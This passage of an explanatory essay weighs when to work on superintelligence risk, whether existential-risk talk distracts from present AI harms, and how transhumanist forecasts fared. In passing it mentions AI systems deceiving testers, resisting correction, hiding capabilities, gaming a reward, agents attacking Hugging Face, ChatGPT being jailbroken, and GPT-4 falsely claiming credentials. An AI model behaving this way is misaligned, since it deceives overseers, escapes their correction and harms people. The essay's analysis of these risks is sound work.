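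Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how their systems work. Companies that expect to profit also have a reason to play down the danger. When signatories of an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company paused.

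The companies' attitudes have since changed somewhat, and by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejected a broad slowdown and argued that companies can move quickly and pause when a system isn't safe (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*). That is also a checkpoint, but each company would have to enforce it alone while its rivals carried on. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down together could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

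An economy also has no checkpoints unless people set them up, as they do at a border. One firm automates a warehouse and another a mine, each for good reasons, and nobody ever votes on a fully automated economy. Anyone who plans to rely on checkpoints therefore needs people to work on them in advance, by choosing the warning signs, building the tests and settling who can order a halt. The argument for waiting justifies putting off drastic action, but not that work.

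### Asteroids and aliens

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has made the best-known case for starting early. He and Ng once agreed that general AI was far off. In his first Reith Lecture for the BBC in 2021, Russell said that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI", according to the Herald, but he denied that this was a reason to wait.

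Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they would need.

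The asteroid analogy answers the claim that a danger can wait just because it is distant, but it describes AI poorly in several ways. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and arrival date, while nobody can do this for superintelligence. An asteroid also approaches whether or not people act, but superintelligence will come only if people build it, so they could gain time by building more slowly. Finally, people who want to deflect an asteroid know roughly what they have to push, whereas the equivalent task for superintelligence is less clear.

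Richards and colleagues use asteroids to argue the opposite. A large impact is a known risk to human survival, yet society spends relatively little on preventing one and concentrates on more pressing problems. The two comparisons are compatible, because Russell assumes astronomers have detected an asteroid, while Richards and colleagues describe one that may never come. But people do some early work even on undetected asteroids. Astronomers search the sky for them, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test whether the impact could change the asteroid's orbit.

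In another of Russell's comparisons, retold in Time, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The story is a good joke about complacency, but it assumes most of what sceptics deny, because the aliens certainly exist, are certainly superior and have said when they are coming. It also makes early work look harder than it is, since researchers can examine today's AI systems but nobody can examine the aliens before they land.

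Russell calls Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars false because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments devote huge resources to making AI more capable. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, which is fairer to the present situation. Ng's comparison is also flawed because overpopulation would build up visibly over generations, and people could respond by sending fewer ships.

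But Russell's version of the space travel comparison assumes that everyone goes at once. A real programme would send a few people first, and its engineers would soon have to deal with the need for air. Ng and Agar expect AI to develop in a similarly gradual way. No such comparison can settle their main disagreement with Russell, which is whether some early mistake could be too large to correct.

### How much warning is enough?

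The case for waiting depends heavily on how early people will get a clear warning that general AI is coming. Suppose a safeguard takes 15 years to develop, an invented figure, and there is an 80 per cent chance that general AI takes longer than that to arrive. The 80 per cent is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied when they gave about a one-in-five chance of general AI by 2039.

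If researchers start now, the safeguard is ready in time in 80 per cent of cases. If they wait for a warning that comes 5 years before general AI, they always finish 10 years late. If the warning comes 20 years before, waiting works as well as starting now. For example, if general AI is 40 years away, they start in year 20 and finish in year 35. If it is 17 years away, the warning has already come, so they start today.

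Ng would say that this overstates the case for starting early, because people who start now don't know what they are designing for. If only a fifth of early work suits the system that people finally build, starting now succeeds in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, of cases.

| Plan | Chance of a suitable safeguard in time |
|---|---|
| Start now, if the work will suit any system | 80% |
| Start now, if a fifth of early work suits the system | 16% |
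| Wait for a warning 5 years ahead | 0% |
| Wait for a warning 20 years ahead, if the later work suits the system | 80% |

A 16 per cent chance is much better than none, but much worse than 80 per cent. If early work is this unreliable and later work always suits the system, waiting is better whenever the chance of getting the long warning is above one in five. But later work won't always suit the system. Someone who started on a safeguard in 2006, with 20 years' notice of the AI agents of 2026, would probably not have designed it for language models.

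Judging by past forecasts, a clear warning 20 years before general AI arrives is unlikely. Experts' forecasts have differed by decades, and in 2022 experts underestimated progress over the next three years. Some people would say that such a warning has already come and that others did not believe it.

Researchers can do some of the work now and leave the rest until later. Suppose the 15 years include 10 years of groundwork that would help with almost any system and 5 years of fitting it to a particular design. If researchers do the groundwork now and leave the fitting until they are warned that general AI is 5 years away, they finish in time whenever general AI is more than 15 years away, which is 80 per cent of cases. They do as well with a short warning as others would with a long one, provided they can tell which work is groundwork.

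### What the timing problem means for laws

Legislators also have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. By the time they know the effects, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which treated dust from untarred roads, the problem its members could see, as the most serious one.

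People often cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to act early, but it is equally a reason not to act in ignorance. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong. For AI, this would favour releasing a model through a service that the company can withdraw over publishing it for anyone to copy. Ng would object that free models let small companies compete with large ones, and caution would indeed reduce that competition. The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because people can learn about a technology before they depend on it, for example by testing a system before release.

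The International AI Safety Report calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave them unprepared for a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Strong evidence may also be hard to get for reasons peculiar to superintelligence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) notes that Szilard and Einstein could bring President Roosevelt a detailed case about uranium. But he points out that any route to catastrophe that people can now describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. A convincing argument would probably also lead people to prevent the disaster, and those who can think of a detailed plan for extinction are rightly reluctant to publish it.

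Sceptics can fairly complain that this excuses believers from ever producing evidence for the last stage of the argument. But researchers can still look for evidence on the earlier stages, such as whether systems resist correction or hide what they can do, and a legislator is entitled to ask for it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose to reduce the dilemma by first passing laws that make it easier to find out about the risks. Governments could, for example, require companies to register powerful models and report accidents, let outsiders assess the systems, and protect employees who raise concerns. The three support basing policy on evidence, but argue that legislators who demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel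 companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

Ng accuses companies of the reverse, exaggerating the danger to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Companies have had both motives at different times, so their motives are a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. A duty to report accidents needs less justification than a ban, because the reports are useful whether Ng or Russell is right. The paperwork is still a burden, though, and a heavier one for a small company than for OpenAI.

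European legislators have already acted, though the dispute continues. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of human control among the systemic risks of powerful models, in the same paragraph as cyberattacks and major accidents.

### Work that keeps its value

Early work is most likely to last if it depends on features that almost any dangerous system would share with today's systems. People in some organisation will build the system, it will run on physical computers, and somebody will have to decide whether to trust it. Methods for catching a system that deceives its testers, accident reports, and the legal authority to shut a system down should therefore remain useful in some form. A clear account of what it means for a machine to accept correction should also remain useful, and philosophers can work on one without knowing how anyone will build the machine.

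Even Richards and colleagues, who don't want extinction by AI to be a global priority, support some of this work. They expect immediate benefits from research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. A system that manipulates people can damage a democracy without being superintelligent, so the research would be worth paying for even if Ng's odds were right.

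Other work is riskier to do early. Tools for examining the inside of a neural network may be useless if general AI turns out not to be a neural network, and Swoboda and colleagues warn that these tools can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Russell wanted researchers to replace the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. That description fits the boat-racing program better than it fits a language model, which first learns by predicting text. A legal threshold based on the amount of computing used in training can also go out of date within a few years, as engineers learn to train equally capable systems with less computing.

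Detailed rules for living alongside a superintelligence can wait, because nobody yet knows what they should cover. People who want to postpone the rest of the ethical work too should be able to say what warning would persuade them to start, and how many years they would then have to finish it.

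## Does attention to superintelligence come at the expense of present harms?

Someone who spends a year on how to control a superintelligence can't spend the same year on software that misjudges prisoners up for parole. Many critics think the people whom AI already harms are paying for the early work on superintelligence. Their complaint is known as the distraction argument:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
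2. Existential risk takes a share of them.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. Present harms deserve that share more.

If concern about superintelligence takes attention away from present harms, and those harms deserve more attention, people should talk less about existential risk. Researchers can check whether present harms are losing attention, but no measurement can settle which problem deserves more.

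Nordmann made an early version of this argument in 2007, using the examples of immortality and mind-reading machines. He called ethical concern "a scarce resource" and thought ethicists were squandering it on incredible futures while neglecting present technologies. He is plainly right that an individual philosopher has limited time. But a society's concern about a technology can grow, because a frightening story can make people notice a technology they had ignored, and some of them may go on to work on its ordinary problems.

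In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. A few weeks earlier, leading researchers and company heads had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial objected that doomsday talk encouraged nations to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. It also objected that such talk let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

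In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argued that headlines about extinction divert attention from immediate harms, but they didn't measure any diversion. They compared the alarm to a Buddhist tale in which a hare is hit on the head by a fruit, decides that the earth is ending, and starts a stampede. They cited a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom worried about problems such as entrenched bias and easier fraud, but the pollsters had asked about AI in science, where extinction would hardly come up. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also suspected that talk of superintelligence may distract people, so the opinion is fairly common, but it is still only an opinion. Jecker and colleagues end more mildly than *Nature*, by asking readers to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

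### The harms in question

In a preliminary study that Jecker and colleagues cite, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also report racial bias in software used to predict crime and decide sentences and parole. In 2023 an American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In another test, GPT-4 answered a patient's question about a diabetes drug by claiming to have a master's degree in public health and a family history of the disease. About 90 per cent of people in Mozambique have no internet access, so they hardly appear in AI training data.

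*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, gives further examples of present harms: an algorithm dictates the movements of Amazon warehouse workers, automated weapons target Palestinian neighbourhoods, and Elon Musk's AI company pollutes the air in a working-class, largely Black part of Memphis. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* includes an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day.

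These harms range from a lawyer being fined to a neighbourhood being bombed. If attention is fixed, they also compete with one another for it. Every article about artists who lose work to AI would then take attention from people whom a biased program keeps in prison, but critics rarely object to such articles. They seem to assume that existential risk draws attention away from present harms in a way that present harms don't draw it from one another, which might be true but needs evidence.

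### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people less worried about what AI does now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

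Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms, and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter. Only the third experiment included all three questions.

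The existential headlines did have an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. What matters for the distraction argument is how they changed people's views of *immediate* harms, where a negative number would be a sign of distraction:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
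|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many is likely to produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, so there was some sign of distraction, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop in concern is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

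In the third experiment, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a compatible conclusion from a different starting point. They want the public to press for better governance of AI, and they think campaigns about extinction have failed to achieve this. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about more personal concerns, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the public is less readily concerned about extinction than about these issues.

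A rating scale has a serious limitation as a test of the distraction argument, because participants don't have to choose between risks. They can give both biased software and extinction nine out of ten, but a newspaper can't put both at the top of the front page. The participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from following the news for three years. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That claim is more careful than the paper's title and fits the results better.

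### Newsrooms, legislatures and research budgets

Critics such as *Nature*'s editors worry more about institutions than about survey respondents. A parliamentary committee could spend its hearings on superintelligence even if every voter still cared about biased software.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) points out that more attention to existential risk must reduce attention to present harms if the total is fixed, but that it may also enlarge the total. Suppose an editor runs ten stories a month about the dangers of AI, three on existential risk and seven on present harms. If she doubles the stories on existential risk and still runs ten, stories on present harms drop to four. If readers' new interest persuades her to run sixteen, stories on present harms rise to ten, even though their share falls from 70 to about 63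 per cent. In the second case, a critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the amount could both be right.

Häggström reports that a researcher named Grunewald tracked several measures of attention to AI ethics after existential risk became front-page news in the spring of 2023, and found that attention and resources rose substantially during the rest of the year. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches for present harms grew or held steady, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money. These findings are evidence that concern about present harms didn't collapse. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier and GPT-4 that spring, which was bound to make people think more about every aspect of AI. Present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction, and Häggström acknowledges that the figures can't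 support strong conclusions about causes.

Swoboda and colleagues ask the same causal question about investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, and critics partly attribute this growth to talk of all-powerful machines. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the investors and frightened the researchers.

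The record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan draws the opposite conclusion from the same order, because its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Both descriptions are accurate. A law can mention discrimination without requiring anyone to do much about it, so counting the subjects that laws mention is a poor way to test whether concern about superintelligence distracts from present harms.

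Britain comes closest to an open trade-off between extreme risks and present harms. O'Sullivan notes that its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce concerned with extreme risks. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the government emphasised crime and national security, and an institute can leave bias to other regulators if they have enough staff. Showing that people affected by biased software lost out would require evidence that those regulators received less money or did less work.

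O'Sullivan also claims that young researchers follow money and prestige towards superintelligence and away from present harms. This is plausible, since philanthropists have put significant sums into AI safety, but he gives no figures. Grant records, job advertisements and the subjects of doctoral theses could show whether he is right, but no one has yet collected them. The evidence so far suggests that the public can worry about both kinds of danger, but it doesn't show how research careers have been affected.

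### What deserves the attention?

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. But their version of it ends with the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms, and lacks a necessary premise about which problem matters more. If a fire breaks out while the fire brigade is inspecting smoke alarms, the fire rightly takes attention from the alarms.

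Häggström therefore thinks the core issue is whether the existential risk is real. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, diverting even a little money to it is a waste. But silence about a real risk would be a far more serious mistake than publishing a few articles fewer on bias. Häggström says that ethicists who dismiss the danger usually give him weak arguments or none, and that they tell people in AI safety to be quiet much more often than the reverse. He acknowledges that he belongs mainly to the AI safety side, so his judgment of which arguments are weak may not be neutral.

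In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers *Nature*'s editors with the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people for suspected heart attacks because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the human species. He concludes that those who want to set the danger aside need to be exceptionally sure they are right, and that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have been that sure.

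This is a good reply to people who want to stop discussing superintelligence, but a weaker one to people who only want the money divided differently. Price's principle gives no rule for how much to spend on superintelligence rather than present harms, just as a policy of admitting every patient with chest pain doesn't settle how many beds to take from people with broken legs. He accepts that time and money are limited, and wants one community to deal with short-term and long-term dangers together.

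Jecker and colleagues appeal to fairness. They want society to give special attention to groups it has historically disadvantaged, and algorithmic bias often harms these groups. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom they quote, asks why anyone guided by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, would buy bed nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". An apocalypse would also kill the people who need bed nets, so fairness doesn't automatically favour present harms. Fairness still counts against making the poorest people wait for help with a certain harm while others study an uncertain one.

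The answer also depends on who is choosing. A hospital whose software misdiagnoses Black patients owes them a correction, however likely extinction is, and can't excuse itself by saying that superintelligence is a bigger problem. A donor who has harmed nobody is freer to compare the two causes by how much good her money would do. The premise that present harms deserve more attention is therefore close to certain for the hospital but open to dispute for the donor.

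### Who gains from the talk?

A more hostile version of the complaint is that AI companies spread the fear on purpose. O'Sullivan argues that by warning of a godlike machine, their leaders present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. He says this lets them ask for huge investments and light regulation, and makes questions about wages or surveillance look petty by comparison. He thinks predictions that general AI will arrive in five to twenty years are especially convenient, because the date is near enough to attract money now and far enough off to delay accountability. The 2026 review by Bareis and colleagues gives his complaint some support, because almost none of the 81 academic papers on existential risk that they read discussed the money or politics behind AI.

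O'Sullivan's best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies stop talking about saving humanity as soon as it threatens profit. The episode is a strong reason not to rely on a company to restrain itself, but it has no bearing on whether the machines are dangerous.

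A speaker's interests matter when we have to take the speaker's word. If an executive would warn of extinction 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, because the warnings impress investors, his warning is not evidence of danger. Suppose an engineer who could lose her job for speaking up would do so 30 per cent of the time if the danger was real and 3 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Her warning should multiply our odds that the danger is real by ten. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. That makes his testimony more useful than that of someone still selling the product, though he could be mistaken.

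An argument differs from testimony because people can check its premises for themselves. The claim that a badly chosen reward leads a program astray is true whether a critic or a chief executive makes it, and anyone can watch the boat go in circles. Good reasons to distrust an executive therefore undermine his testimony but not the argument. Similarly, Häggström guesses at why ethicists dismiss existential risk, suggesting for example that years of jokes about the Terminator films have persuaded them. He may be right about some of them, but their conclusion could still be correct even if their reasons are silly.

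It is also hard to tell where the companies' interests lie. O'Sullivan thinks talk of extinction helps them avoid regulation, whereas Andrew Ng thinks they use it to obtain regulation that hurts smaller rivals. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such talk would be a good way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters tend to want more of it. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. If so, the company didn't always want the danger discussed. O'Sullivan thought competition ruled out any genuine pause, but by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development. Companies that are ahead may also benefit from a general slowdown, however.

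The sceptics have interests too. When Nick Clegg doubted futuristic predictions and wanted present problems to have our full attention, he was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which makes powerful AI models. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in it, so having one isn't enough to refute a person's argument.

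Conflicts of interest are a good reason to limit what AI companies decide. Jecker and colleagues describe a conflict of interest as a secondary interest, such as profit, that tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one, such as public safety. The usual remedy is to let the interested party give evidence but have someone else decide. That would be sensible for AI whether the danger from superintelligence is real or invented.

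### Common ground, and where it runs out

Several writers have tried to resolve this dispute by arguing that it rests on a confused distinction. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four different questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon the effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. An issue can be near-term on one of these questions and long-term on another. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, existing systems did immediate harm, but the incident was also the kind of loss of control that people fear from superintelligence, so both camps have reason to address it.

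Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the camps make an "incompletely theorised agreement", an idea they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such an agreement, people support the same rule for different reasons. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both vote to give outside researchers access to AI models without settling which danger is greater. These agreements become fragile once there are details to decide, such as what the researchers should test first. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that the two kinds of work are compatible, and Price cites them for the view that a combined approach is less wasteful than two separate fields.

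Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that present harms could themselves add up to an existential risk. She distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions such as manipulation, surveillance and economic shocks slowly weaken society until a crisis brings it down. If this is possible, someone who fights misinformation may also be protecting humanity's future. But it is hard to say how much damage a society can absorb, since societies also recover and adapt. And some present harms, such as the injustice of biased hiring software, matter even if they never threaten civilisation.

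Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise think that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Some critics conclude that such work is all we need. They argue that AI endangers us only through human carelessness, greed or malice, so if people reduce these failings for ordinary reasons, the existential risk will shrink too. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we can't know which failings matter most without studying the catastrophes they might cause. They also doubt that every danger comes from an individual failing, because researchers working separately could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous together.

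Häggström borrows his best example of shared interest from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had gotten it to produce racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Alexander pointed out that the people who want less racist AI and the people who fear murderous AI have the same problem, that the companies can't control what they build.

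Some measures help with both problems, while others help mainly with one:

| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outside testers | Reveals whether diagnoses differ by race | Reveals whether a model deceives its testers |
| Compulsory incident reports | Expose repeated errors | Expose early failures of control |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps staff report illegal surveillance | Helps staff report unsafe training |
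| Rules for very large models only | Miss most hiring and parole software | Cover the systems most likely to be dangerous |
| Bias audits of hiring software | Address the harm directly | Do almost nothing |

Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power do create a conflict between addressing superintelligence and addressing present harms. A program that sorts job applications may be too small for such rules to cover. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a bill about the largest models, saying it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. Legislators can pass a separate law for smaller models, but it would need its own hearings, drafting and inspectors.

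Technical work on the two problems can also conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data. This may reduce offensive output, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to stop a capable system from pursuing a harmful goal. A company with one team for both problems has to decide how much of the team's time to spend cleaning data.

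Work on superintelligence and work on present harms compete most directly for a foundation's next hire or grant. A foundation choosing between a study of parole software and a study of whether AI agents resist being shut down should compare what each would achieve. It shouldn't choose a poor proposal just because the harm from bias is real or the stakes of superintelligence are enormous.

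## Do hopes of transcending human limits deserve ethical treatment now?

Nordmann was mainly criticizing attention to hopes, such as people who never age and machines that carry thoughts out of the brain, when he complained that ethicists were wasting scarce concern. These hopes compete for attention just as fears do. They also affect the argument about danger, because the prospect of curing ageing is one of the strongest reasons given for building superintelligence soon.

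### A century of forecasts

*Daedalus*, a paper the biologist J. B. S. Haldane read at Cambridge in 1923, includes an imaginary student's essay written 150 years later. In the essay, scientists grow the first child outside a woman's body in 1951, and by 1968 France produces 60,000 such children a year. Neither has happened. Louise Brown, born in 1978, was conceived in a laboratory dish, but her mother carried her through pregnancy. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept fetal lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, which is still far from growing a child outside the body.

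In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that people would live for 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, after which surgeons would move their brains into short, rigid cylinders with mechanical senses. He didn't predict when this would become possible. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, but he put much of his hope in better education and living conditions. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s.

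Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors will revive them, began in the 1960s, and no one has been revived so far. Nordmann recalled that the public used to wish cryonics customers well but consider the scheme ludicrous. He thought nanotechnology had since made equally extravagant hopes respectable.

Two more recent forecasts included dates. In 2004 the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wrote for the BBC that a full set of treatments for ageing should work in mice within ten years, and perhaps in people ten years after that. The best drug combination reported by 2025 extended mouse lifespans by about 30 per cent, which is impressive but far short of what he described. In fairness, he never got the money he asked for. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil described a 2019 in which life expectancy exceeded a hundred years. The world average that year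 was about 73, and even in Japan it was about 84.

Kurzweil did better at predicting progress in machines. In the same book he expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029, which seemed outlandish to many people then and no longer does. This may be partly because engineers can test a program in an afternoon, while researchers may have to wait decades to learn whether a drug extends human life. Superintelligence might speed up the research, but the hope of longer life would then depend on a machine that doesn't exist, and researchers would still have to wait while patients lived through the trials.

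### Glasses, vaccines and endless life

Nordmann agreed that technology improves people's lives, but he denied that any known technology removes their limits. A lever lets a weak person move a heavy object, and a railway carries slow bodies quickly. Glasses let a short-sighted person read, but the print blurs again when she takes them off. He called such gains "enhancement effects" and counted Viagra and cosmetic surgery among them. He did not object to ethical debate about these, since people can already have them.

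The visions he criticised involved removing the limit itself, so that people would stop ageing, gain a new sense or live without a body. He thought all of these would need profound scientific breakthroughs.

The boundary is less clear than Nordmann's examples suggest. He lists vaccination as an enhancement effect, but a vaccine can change the immune system for life and, unlike a pair of glasses, can't be taken off. A drug that slowed ageing by a tenth would be even harder to classify, because it would lengthen life, as clean water did, but by moving a biological limit. De Grey, whom Nordmann quotes, sees no difference between saving someone with medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

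Nordmann expected counterexamples, and said the distinction concerns people's attitudes more than the size of the change. Some people accept that they are vulnerable and look for tools to help them cope, while others treat vulnerability as an unfortunate accident that technology should correct. This answers the counterexamples, but it means the distinction can't be used to classify technologies, since two patients could take the same pill with opposite attitudes. A better way to decide which debates are premature is to ask whether a proposal needs a breakthrough that nobody has made.

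### Did the paralysed patients learn to talk?

His own best case was the workshop forecast that by 2020 paralysed patients might communicate through a brain–computer interface at nearly the speed of speech. Results published since then show how the forecast turned out. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute, and the table counts five letters as a word.

| Year of result | What the patient did | Words per minute |
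|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Chose letters by concentrating | 1 |
| 2017 | Moved a cursor over an on-screen keyboard | 8 |
| 2020 | Tried to write letters by hand | 18 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak (two patients, in separate studies) | 62 and 78 |
| 2025 | Tried to speak, in nearly two years of use at home | 56 |

By 2020 the best of these patients was writing at about an eighth of the speed of speech. The forecast was badly wrong, though he still wrote about four times as fast as he would have if engineers had added the same number of bits each year. In 2023 the implants got about one word in four wrong when patients used a large vocabulary. The man who used an implant at home, a patient of a University of California, Davis group, had a system that was slower than the fastest of 2023 but far more accurate. By early 2026 about twenty people, also seriously disabled, had joined trials run by Neuralink,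 Elon Musk's implant company.

Nordmann was right to distrust the curve. Progress came from researchers finding better tasks, first handwriting and then speech, and using neural networks to interpret the signals, rather than from patients continuing to improve at the same task. The 2006 minutes gave no basis for predicting when those ideas would come. He was also right that controlling a device is different from transmitting a thought, because most speech implants pick up the brain's instructions to the lips, tongue and larynx. The people who benefited had limited bodies and regained part of an ability they had lost.

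But he made a forecast of his own, which has proved only partly right. In a footnote he asked why brain implants should impress anyone when data gloves and similar devices would improve sooner, and called the prospects of invasive enhancement "doomed from the start". For healthy people he is probably still right, since a phone costs less than brain surgery. But patients with implants reached half the normal speed of speech only three years after the date in the minutes, and a reader in 2007 could easily have concluded from his footnote that speech through an implant was a fantasy.

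The worry about privacy has also become more practical. Nordmann described a 2006 conference at which lawyers and data protection experts discussed whether brain images would need privacy protection if thoughts turned out to be physical things in the brain. He approved of a speaker who undermined the premise. In 2025 a Stanford-led team reported that implants could decode sentences that patients only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent of the words correct. In some tests the system also picked up numbers that patients were counting silently and had not been asked to communicate. The researchers tried a safeguard in which the system ignored inner speech until the patient thought of a password.

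That is still very far from reading a passer-by's mind, because the patients had electrodes in their brains and had helped to train the system. Yet Chile had already amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024. Legislators who waited for a thought-reading machine before considering privacy would have found the rules harder to write.

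### Is it wrong to want more?

Some people might oppose raising intelligence even if it could be done safely. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for whether people oppose such a change for good reasons or only because they prefer what they are used to. Under the test, anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad must say whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they owe an explanation of why the present level is best. Sometimes people can give one, as when a doctor who opposes both raising and lowering body temperature by three degrees explains that the body's chemistry depends on its present temperature.

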